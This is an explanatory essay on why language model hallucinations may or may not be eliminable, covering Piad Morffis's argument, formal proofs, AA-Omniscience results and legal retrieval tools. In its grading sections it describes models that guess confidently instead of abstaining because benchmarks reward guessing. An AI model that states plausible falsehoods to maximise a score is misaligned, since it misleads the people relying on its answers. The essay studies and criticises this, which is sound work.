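# Alejandro Piad Morffis on why language model hallucinations cannot be fully eliminated

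## Piad Morffis's argument that language models must sometimes hallucinate

A language model is a program that writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, choosing one, and repeating. ChatGPT, Claude and other widely used chatbots run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements worded as confidently as true ones. Developers have worked hard to make these errors rarer, but some computer scientists think they cannot be eliminated entirely because they come from how the models work rather than from a fixable defect.

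Alejandro Piad Morffis is a computer scientist who argues that the limits of language models come from their design. He describes himself in the online profile *Alejandro Piad* as a professor and researcher at the University of Havana. The bibliography *Alejandro Piad-Morffis* lists at least 19 papers between 2013 and 2025, many on extracting knowledge from medical texts and a couple on fake news. He also writes a newsletter, which has been called The Computist Journal and Mostly Harmless Ideas. He does not oppose the technology, and in May 2024 he was publishing tutorials on how to build chatbots.

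### How a model produces a false birthday

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by rewarding answers that people prefer. This changes the probabilities, but the model still writes one token at a time.

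Suppose the text so far is "The violinist Irena Kolvaric was born on", where Kolvaric is an obscure (and here invented) musician whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Sentences of this shape nearly always continue with a date, so the model puts nearly all its probability on dates, although it has no information that favours the right one. If we treat each date as a single token, the probabilities might look like this:

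| Continuation | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| 14 March | 6% |
| 2 June | 5% |
| 21 September | 4% |
| 1 January | 3% |
| the other 361 dates together | 82% |

Her real birthday is 9 November, which falls in the last row. The program draws a date at random in proportion to these numbers and gets 2 June, so the finished sentence is grammatical and specific but wrong.

The model completes "The capital of France is" by the same procedure, and *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026) points out that it does not look this fact up either. The training text was overwhelmingly consistent about the answer, so the most probable continuation, "Paris", is also the true one. For rare or thinly documented facts, the most probable continuation can be false and still read just as well. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, puts it more bluntly in Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light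 on AI Hallucinations*, where she calls hallucinations "a feature rather than a bug" because the incentive is to produce plausible text, not factual text.

Real models behave much like the invented one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001.

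Researchers do not all use "hallucination" in the same way. Kalai and colleagues mean plausible falsehoods, which is the sense used here, but they note that others commonly use it for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, such as a wrong birthday, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the prompt.

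### The argument from design

Piad Morffis makes his case about design in an essay on reasoning. An undated one-paragraph summary, daily.dev's *Why large language models cannot still actually reason*, outlines the essay. He starts by observing that language models can imitate human reasoning but often fail at complex tasks that need deep logical deduction. This observation describes the models of the time and becomes more dated with each new release, but the two premises he uses to explain it are meant to last longer.

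One premise is that the models are stochastic, meaning that their output depends partly on chance, as in the birthday example. The other is that their capacity for computation is fixed, so a model does a set amount of arithmetic for each token, whether it is completing a nursery rhyme or working out a hard step in a proof. From these he concludes that language models cannot carry out consistent, open-ended reasoning, and that they are in essence "very large finite automata" rather than Turing-complete systems. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

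He then considers the obvious remedies. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives it more tokens and so more computation to work with. Self-critique has the model examine its own answer. According to daily.dev's summary, he regards both as promising but insufficient. He thinks connecting the model to external tools can help, but the randomness remains. He advises care in interpreting what looks like reasoning.

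All of this concerns reasoning, and the summary does not mention hallucination, but the argument can be extended to it. A failed deduction, written out fluently, is a plausible false statement, so a model that cannot reason consistently will sometimes hallucinate when it answers questions that depend on reasoning. By the same argument, neither a larger model nor fine-tuning would remove the problem, because a larger model is still a finite automaton and fine-tuning changes the probabilities but the model still samples from them. These conclusions follow from his premises, but the summary does not attribute them to him.

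Of Morffis's two premises, the one about computation seems to me the weaker support for his claim about hallucination. Giving Irena Kolvaric's birthday requires no deduction. The model lacks the date, and a Turing-complete machine that lacked it would do no better. A printed table of birthdays can be perfectly accurate with no computing power at all. Every physical computer has finite memory, so a laptop is also, strictly speaking, a very large finite automaton, and people trust laptops with their accounts. Even the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are not clear evidence for him, since counting through eight letters takes hardly any computation. A more likely cause is that the model receives the word as tokens rather than separate letters. The limit on computation matters for long problems that need more work than the model can do in the tokens it has, but it does not explain the hallucinations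 people most often complain about, such as invented dates or titles.

### What random sampling explains

The randomness is optional. Red Hat's *When LLMs day dream* describes how an operator can run a model "greedily", so that it always takes the most probable word. But for the violinist, a greedy model would write the same wrong date, 14 March, every time.

We can put a number on how little this helps. Suppose the model has good calibration, meaning that its probabilities agree with how often the corresponding statements are true: across many obscure people for whom it gives some date a 6% chance, about 6% really have that birthday. Then a greedy program, which always picks the 6% date, is right 6% of the time. A program that samples is right only when its draw happens to coincide with the truth, and the chance of that is the sum of the squared probabilities:

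0.06² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 361 × (0.82/361)² ≈ 0.01

So the error rate is about 99% with sampling and 94% without it. Nearly all of the error occurs because the model lacks the information to determine the date but gives one anyway.

Sampling does more harm when the most probable continuation is the correct one. In a deduction of 1,000 tokens, where the correct token has a probability of 99.9% at every step and a single wrong token spoils the result, the chance that random sampling gets every token right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A greedy program, which always picks the most probable token, would get every token right. Piad Morffis's worry about consistency has real force in cases like this, which fits his essay's focus on reasoning. But the 37% figure assumes that the model never corrects a wrong step, and an operator can reduce the randomness when the result matters.

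The same distinction applies to his remark that tools help but leave the randomness in place. One such tool, retrieval augmentation (RAG), finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Piad Morffis published a tutorial in May 2024 that combines it with Google Search to build, in the words of its subtitle, "a bot that knows about everything". If the search finds a biography of Kolvaric, the probability of "9 November" might rise from a fraction of a percent to 99%. Sampling would still produce some other date about once in a hundred answers, and running the model greedily would prevent this. Neither retrieval nor running the model greedily helps if the biography has the wrong date or the search finds a different Kolvaric. An outside checker, a program or person separate from the model that tests its output before use, could also catch a wrong date produced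 by sampling if it has an independent way to verify the answer.

Randomness can help reveal hallucinations. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, the inconsistency was a sign that the model lacked the correct date. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations. A greedy program would have repeated the same false date all three times, making the error look much more trustworthy.

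Random sampling doesn't have to produce falsehoods either, since it can produce a false statement only if that statement has some probability to begin with. If post-training moved all the probability from the dates to various ways of saying "I don't know", the program would never give Kolvaric a false birthday, however randomly it sampled. Researchers call this abstention. It leaves the user without an answer, but the model had no reliable way to produce the correct birthday anyway.

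So the case for unavoidable hallucination cannot rest on sampling. It needs a reason why a model trained on text would give false statements substantial probability, and why later training would not shift that probability to declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues offer a reason for the initial probability that does not depend on next-token prediction. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and see no statistical importance in generating one word at a time, which human speakers also do.

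## What mathematical proofs say about unavoidable hallucination

The claim that hallucinations "cannot be eliminated" can mean at least three things: that no model answers every possible question correctly, that a base model which closely matches its training text must produce some false statements, or that even a finished system free to reply "I don't know" must state falsehoods. Computer scientists have proved versions of the first two claims. The third is false in general, because a simple program can avoid every falsehood by declining most questions.

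### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no model answers everything correctly. They reduce the problem to a "ground truth" function f, which assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. By their definition a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It goes like this:

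1. List every possible input: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Each model gets a separate entry for every stage of its training (after no examples, after one, after two).
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and write the model's output in each cell.
4. Go down the diagonal and define the truth as something else. So f(s₀) is any output other than the one h₀ gives for s₀, f(s₁) differs from what h₁ gives for s₁, and so on.

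With invented yes-or-no answers, the corner of the table might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| h₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
| h₂ | no | no | **no** |
| truth f | no | no | yes |

Model h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and every other model on the list is wrong about at least one input. Further training doesn't help, because the further-trained version is already on the list. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result. They make f(s₁) differ from the outputs of both h₀ and h₁, f(s₂) from those of h₀, h₁ and h₂, and so on, so each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The argument works only if a computer could generate the list. Such a list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and they say that this covers all existing language models. For any other computable model,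 they use a list containing only that model.

The proof fixes the models first and then builds a truth to contradict them. A calculator would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is 12, but that is no reason to distrust calculators. A result about our world needs a truth that nobody tailored to the models. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) points out that Church and Turing's work in the 1930s already provides one. It shows that a program forced to answer yes or no to every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop, must get some wrong. So no model answers everything correctly, and the same is true of all other software.

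The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when f gives a different answer, such as "9 November" for a question about a birthday. Yet Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which does not follow from their definition. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". That is correct, but that world may be one where 3 + 8 is 12. If a hallucination has to be a plausible false statement about the actual world, their theorem does not show that a model free to abstain must hallucinate.

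Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raises a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. He accepts that the proof appears accurate but finds it too broad to explain much about why models make up particular things. He adds that models hallucinate even on simple requests, so the problem is wider than the proof shows. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. One of their examples of a problem beyond that reach is listing every string of length n that uses two letters, which means more than a million strings for n = 20. The birthday of Irena Kolvaric, the invented violinist, is a single date, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain why a model gets it wrong.

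### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. Infinitely many questions can together have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user sees one only about once in a million questions.

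They prove that a suitable training procedure can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever mix of questions users ask. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every question has at least one acceptable answer.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same mix that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
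- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs some information about how long the questions tend to be.

The last assumption is very demanding. The procedure in the proof, which Suzuki and colleagues call Rote Memorizer, stores the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. To cover questions of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, its guarantee requires more than 10²⁸ training examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this amount is huge and do not recommend the procedure for real use. They want to show that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. I think they are right, but this offers little reassurance to anyone using a model trained on a realistic amount of text.

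Whether Rote Memorizer hallucinates depends on the definition of hallucination. Under Suzuki and colleagues' assumptions about the data, it either repeats an acceptable answer or returns nothing, so it never states a plausible falsehood. But they count a blank as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a base model that matches its training text well must make errors because real training text has gaps. They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. If the training text never mentions this lunch, nothing else in the text shows whether it happened. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120523.

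Their setting favors the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the world never changes. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and, for their simplest bound, that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. The model is well calibrated, which here means that the probability it gives a group of statements matches how often statements like them occur in real text.

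Some of the facts in the next batch of real text will be missing from the training text. A standard estimate of their share, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of the reported lunches appear only once, about half of the next reports will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to new statements. But it cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Such a model would hallucinate in about half of its statements about lunches.

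The result gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data. It therefore does not explain why models invent references to published articles, since real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They warn that their result should "not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model less well calibrated.

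But poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a model which innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone does not prevent this. Avoiding hallucination therefore requires moving probability from unseen statements to ones the model has seen, which could include "I don't know". The result relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever a model can work out the answer, as with a new sum.

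### Generating and classifying

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the earlier result to other kinds of error and to models that receive questions and may abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version in Nature, restates the mathematics and adds an experiment on grading. The main idea is that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. If no method can reliably tell true birthdays from false ones, a calibrated model cannot reliably produce true ones.

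They make this precise with a yes-or-no task called "Is it valid?" (IIV). The bound uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible texts that contain errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p(x) is the probability of text x in the training distribution, which contains no errors. p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x.
- err is the model's error rate, meaning the total probability it gives to texts in E.
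- err_iiv is the error rate on the yes-or-no task. Half of the test texts come from p and are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The model serves as the classifier: a text counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
- T is the set of all texts that the classifier accepts. δ is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to T and the total that p gives to it, ignoring the sign. It is a weak measure of poor calibration.

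The bound is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can mistakenly accept an error or reject a valid text. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error's probability in the test is only 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model then puts about 30% of its own probability on rejected texts. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that 30% goes to errors.

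To apply the bound to Irena Kolvaric, suppose the model has no information about her and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, while real text about her always gives the true date. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, the classifier rejects every date. It classifies all the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

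If post-training instead moves all the probability to "I don't know", and that reply counts as valid, δ rises to 1 because the model gives a probability of 1 to a reply that never appears in the training text about her. The right-hand side of the bound then falls below zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

Training a base model to match text tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. Measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

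For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they also prove a more specific bound. Let N be the number of training examples and let sr be the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. If each question has |E| possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts appear once, there are 100 million training examples, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then sr is 0.20, 2/|E| is 2/364 or about 0.005, the term with N is about 0.015, and δ is 0, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% here, so the bound can hardly be improved.

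The model may have memorised all the birthdays it saw only once and answer correctly about them. Their number is used to estimate how often questions will concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The bound does not depend on the model's size, so a larger model that matches the same text equally well faces the same limit. Cleaning the training text does not remove the limit either, because the theorem already assumes that the text is free of errors and may contain many "I don't know" replies.

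### Abstention and its price

None of this makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. But it isn't much use as a general assistant, so the harder question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

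Imamura proves a limit on this for some areas of mathematics. A consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always stops can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the undecided ones. So a program that always stops and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. A program that may run forever can do better, because it can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it finds one. This is a worst-case result and does not measure how often a chatbot would need to abstain in ordinary use.

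It also doesn't explain why models guess birthdays when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to grading. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If 14 March has a 6% chance of being Kolvaric's birthday, guessing it scores 0.06 points on average and abstaining scores none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains false statements.

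They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should lose three points. The guess about Kolvaric would then score 0.06 − 0.94 × 3, or about −2.8 on average, so abstaining would be much better.

They tested the effect on four models from 2025, including GPT-5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy scores, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the questions included the scoring rules and each error lost the equivalent of one point, the same method raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. So accuracy scores can make a more cautious model look worse. The experiment does not show how much developers rely on those scores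 to choose models, which is the part of the explanation that most needs evidence.

The proofs therefore support Piad Morffis's claim most clearly for base models, though for reasons other than randomness or limited computation. A calibrated base model of any size must hallucinate about arbitrary facts missing from its training text. The proofs do not support the claim that fine-tuning can never remove hallucinations, because fine-tuning can train a model to abstain. A finished system can avoid false statements altogether, but in some fields it can do so only by declining to answer some questions that have answers.

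## How larger models and further training have changed hallucination rates

Developers have to choose a point between a model that declines every question and one that answers them all. Since November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has measured where models fall in that range with AA-Omniscience, a test that gives separate figures for how much a model gets right and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer.

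### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on language models wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a number. The model gets no documents or web search, and is told that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer.

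A second language model then grades each reply. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The firm reports three measures:

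- Accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a). Of the questions the model did not get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer.
- The net score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a). A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining costs nothing.

It is easy to misread the hallucination rate as the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other a rate of 4%, and neither gives partial answers:

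| | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| False answers | 236 | 16 |
| Declined | 164 | 384 |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 28% | 2.6% |

When models also differ in accuracy, the hallucination rate can be a poor guide to how much to trust their answers. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a hallucination rate of 26%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, against 39% for GPT-5. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, both models were wrong in slightly more than half of the answers they gave, and Haiku's advantage was that it gave far fewer answers.

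### The results from autumn 2026

In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm had removed questions that were no longer hard enough, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, gave a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published by Artificial Analysis in October, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

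The same page gives net scores of 54 for Carbon, 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which also has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The missing figures follow from the formulas. If N is the net score divided by 100 and h is the hallucination rate, accuracy is (N + h)/(1 + h). For Carbon that is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. In the table below, the accuracy figures for Carbon and Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 and the last two columns are calculated in this way and rounded:

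| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Someone who switches from Carbon to Opus 5.5 gets about 7 more right answers per 100 questions and about 13 more wrong ones. The switch is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for a quiz team or for anyone who can check an answer in seconds, but a pharmacist looking up a dose should prefer Carbon.

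Argon has the lowest rate but is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46. With a 4% rate, that means it got less than about 49% of the questions right. Compared with Carbon, it gives perhaps two or three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and at least nine or ten fewer right ones. Caution may not explain the whole gap in right answers, since Argon may have learned fewer of these facts. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 measures the effect of caution more cleanly because it kept the model the same, and it found a loss of about 7 points of accuracy.

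These rates may not carry over to everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, which makes errors more common than on ordinary requests, but Artificial Analysis also urges the model to decline when unsure, which most users don't do. Developers could train a model on the questions the firm has published, but this seems a smaller concern. When the firm compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions, it found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

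### When a newer model guessed more

Newer models have not always hallucinated less. In its April 2025 system card (a report on safety tests) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared o3 with an earlier model, o1. OpenAI had trained both models extensively with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, o3 answered 59% correctly, against 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, against 16% for o1.

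OpenAI's "hallucination rate" seems to be the share of all questions that a model answers falsely, since o3's accuracy and hallucination rate on another test in the same document add up to exactly 100%. If so, o1 left about 37% of the PersonQA questions without a definite answer, and o3 only about 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the hallucination rate would be about 30% for o1 and about 80% for o3.

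This fits OpenAI's account that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and he was unsure that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The change was much smaller on the other test, SimpleQA, which has about four thousand short factual questions. The o3 model got 49% right and 51% wrong, while o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong.

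SimpleQA also provides a striking example of the opposite change. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini, which almost always guesses, with the later gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often abstains:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

Per 1,000 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 20 fewer right answers than the earlier o4-mini and 490 fewer wrong ones, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first. The loss of right answers is very small compared with the drop in errors, though part of the improvement may come from other differences between the models. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini still didn't abstain often enough, since 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong.

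### How much is due to scale and how much to training

A larger model can make fewer false statements because it stores more facts and so has to guess less often. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, it found that larger models tended to be more accurate. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result on PersonQA, where it got 36% right and 48% wrong, to smaller models having less knowledge of the world and tending to hallucinate more.

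A model that knows more can make far fewer errors even if it guesses almost as readily as before. GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models in November 2025, was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on version 1.1, was wrong on about 22%. Its hallucination rate was still about 69%, but there were far fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on about 26%, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size, because developers also change the training data and methods.

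Size has much less effect on how often a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because it guessed less. Artificial Analysis' earlier leaderboard for the first version of the test listed the very small MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Abstaining can be easier for a model that knows less. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that has learned no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether its answer is good enough.

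A very low hallucination rate is therefore not an achievement by itself. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, which reflects both how poorly most of the models did and how the scoring works.

The best evidence for the effect of training comes from successive models with nearly the same accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Artificial Analysis listed their accuracy at 55% and 56%. If the model had merely learned more facts, its accuracy would have risen. The main change was in how it responded when it lacked the answer. Post-training is the most likely cause, although the published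 scores cannot confirm that.

OpenAI later reduced guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. For any given model, though, declining more questions still means fewer right answers, because some of its guesses would have been right.

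Artificial Analysis has also given developers a reason to care about abstention. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the firm's general model ranking, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, which was to change the main rankings instead of adding separate hallucination tests. The scores alone cannot show how much this has influenced developers.

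### What a low rate means for Piad Morffis's claim

Developers have cut guessing by tens of percentage points within a single generation of models, and the most accurate models now get far more questions right than those of 2025. These measurements refute any claim that larger models and fine-tuning leave hallucination about as common as before.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is hard to reconcile with another possible reading of the claim, that random sampling makes the problem persist whatever developers do. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a "temperature" of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens, unless the developer recommends another setting. At 0, a model would always take the most probable token. A model can evidently sample at random and still decline nearly all the questions it cannot answer.

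A rate of 4% is compatible with the more modest claim that a useful model will always hallucinate at least occasionally. Argon failed to answer at least 1,500 of the 3,000 questions correctly, so a 4% rate means it gave around 60 false answers or more, despite clear instructions to decline when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that no model of any size can reach 100% accuracy, because some real questions are ambiguous or depend on information that nobody has. To avoid hallucinating on those questions, a model has to recognise that it should decline.

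But the 4% figure is one model's result at one date, and rates have fallen quickly, so it is not evidence that they cannot fall further. Even a score of 0% would not prove that a model never hallucinates. A model that guessed, on average, on 0.2% of the questions it could not answer would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,500 of them without a false answer. This kind of test can only put an upper limit on how often a model hallucinates.

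## Retrieval and outside checking in law and mathematics

Artificial Analysis gives models no documents to consult, but many products look up information before they answer. Legal research companies have marketed this method, called retrieval augmentation, as a cure for hallucination. Mathematicians have an exceptionally strict outside checker for proofs.

### Where errors enter a retrieval system

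A retrieval system takes a question through five steps. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three systems sold to American lawyers, and their examples show how each step can go wrong:

1. **Query.** The system turns the question into something it can search for, which can itself take legal reasoning. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.
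2. **Search.** The system looks for documents that resemble the query. It cannot find a document missing from its collection, and similar wording can mislead it. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case called Luther v. Locke, by a different judge.
3. **Selection.** The system keeps the documents that seem most relevant, and some may be out of date. For a question about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on a case that described a legal test the Supreme Court had since abandoned.
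4. **Insertion.** The system puts the selected text into the model's input, and an excerpt can omit the sentence that matters. Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. The researchers could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model ignored it.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply with citations, and it can misread what it cites. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, cited the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the Court had held.

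The last kind of error is hard to spot because the case is real and the link works. A lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the sentence it supposedly supports.

### Tests of legal research tools

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them about 85% of the time.

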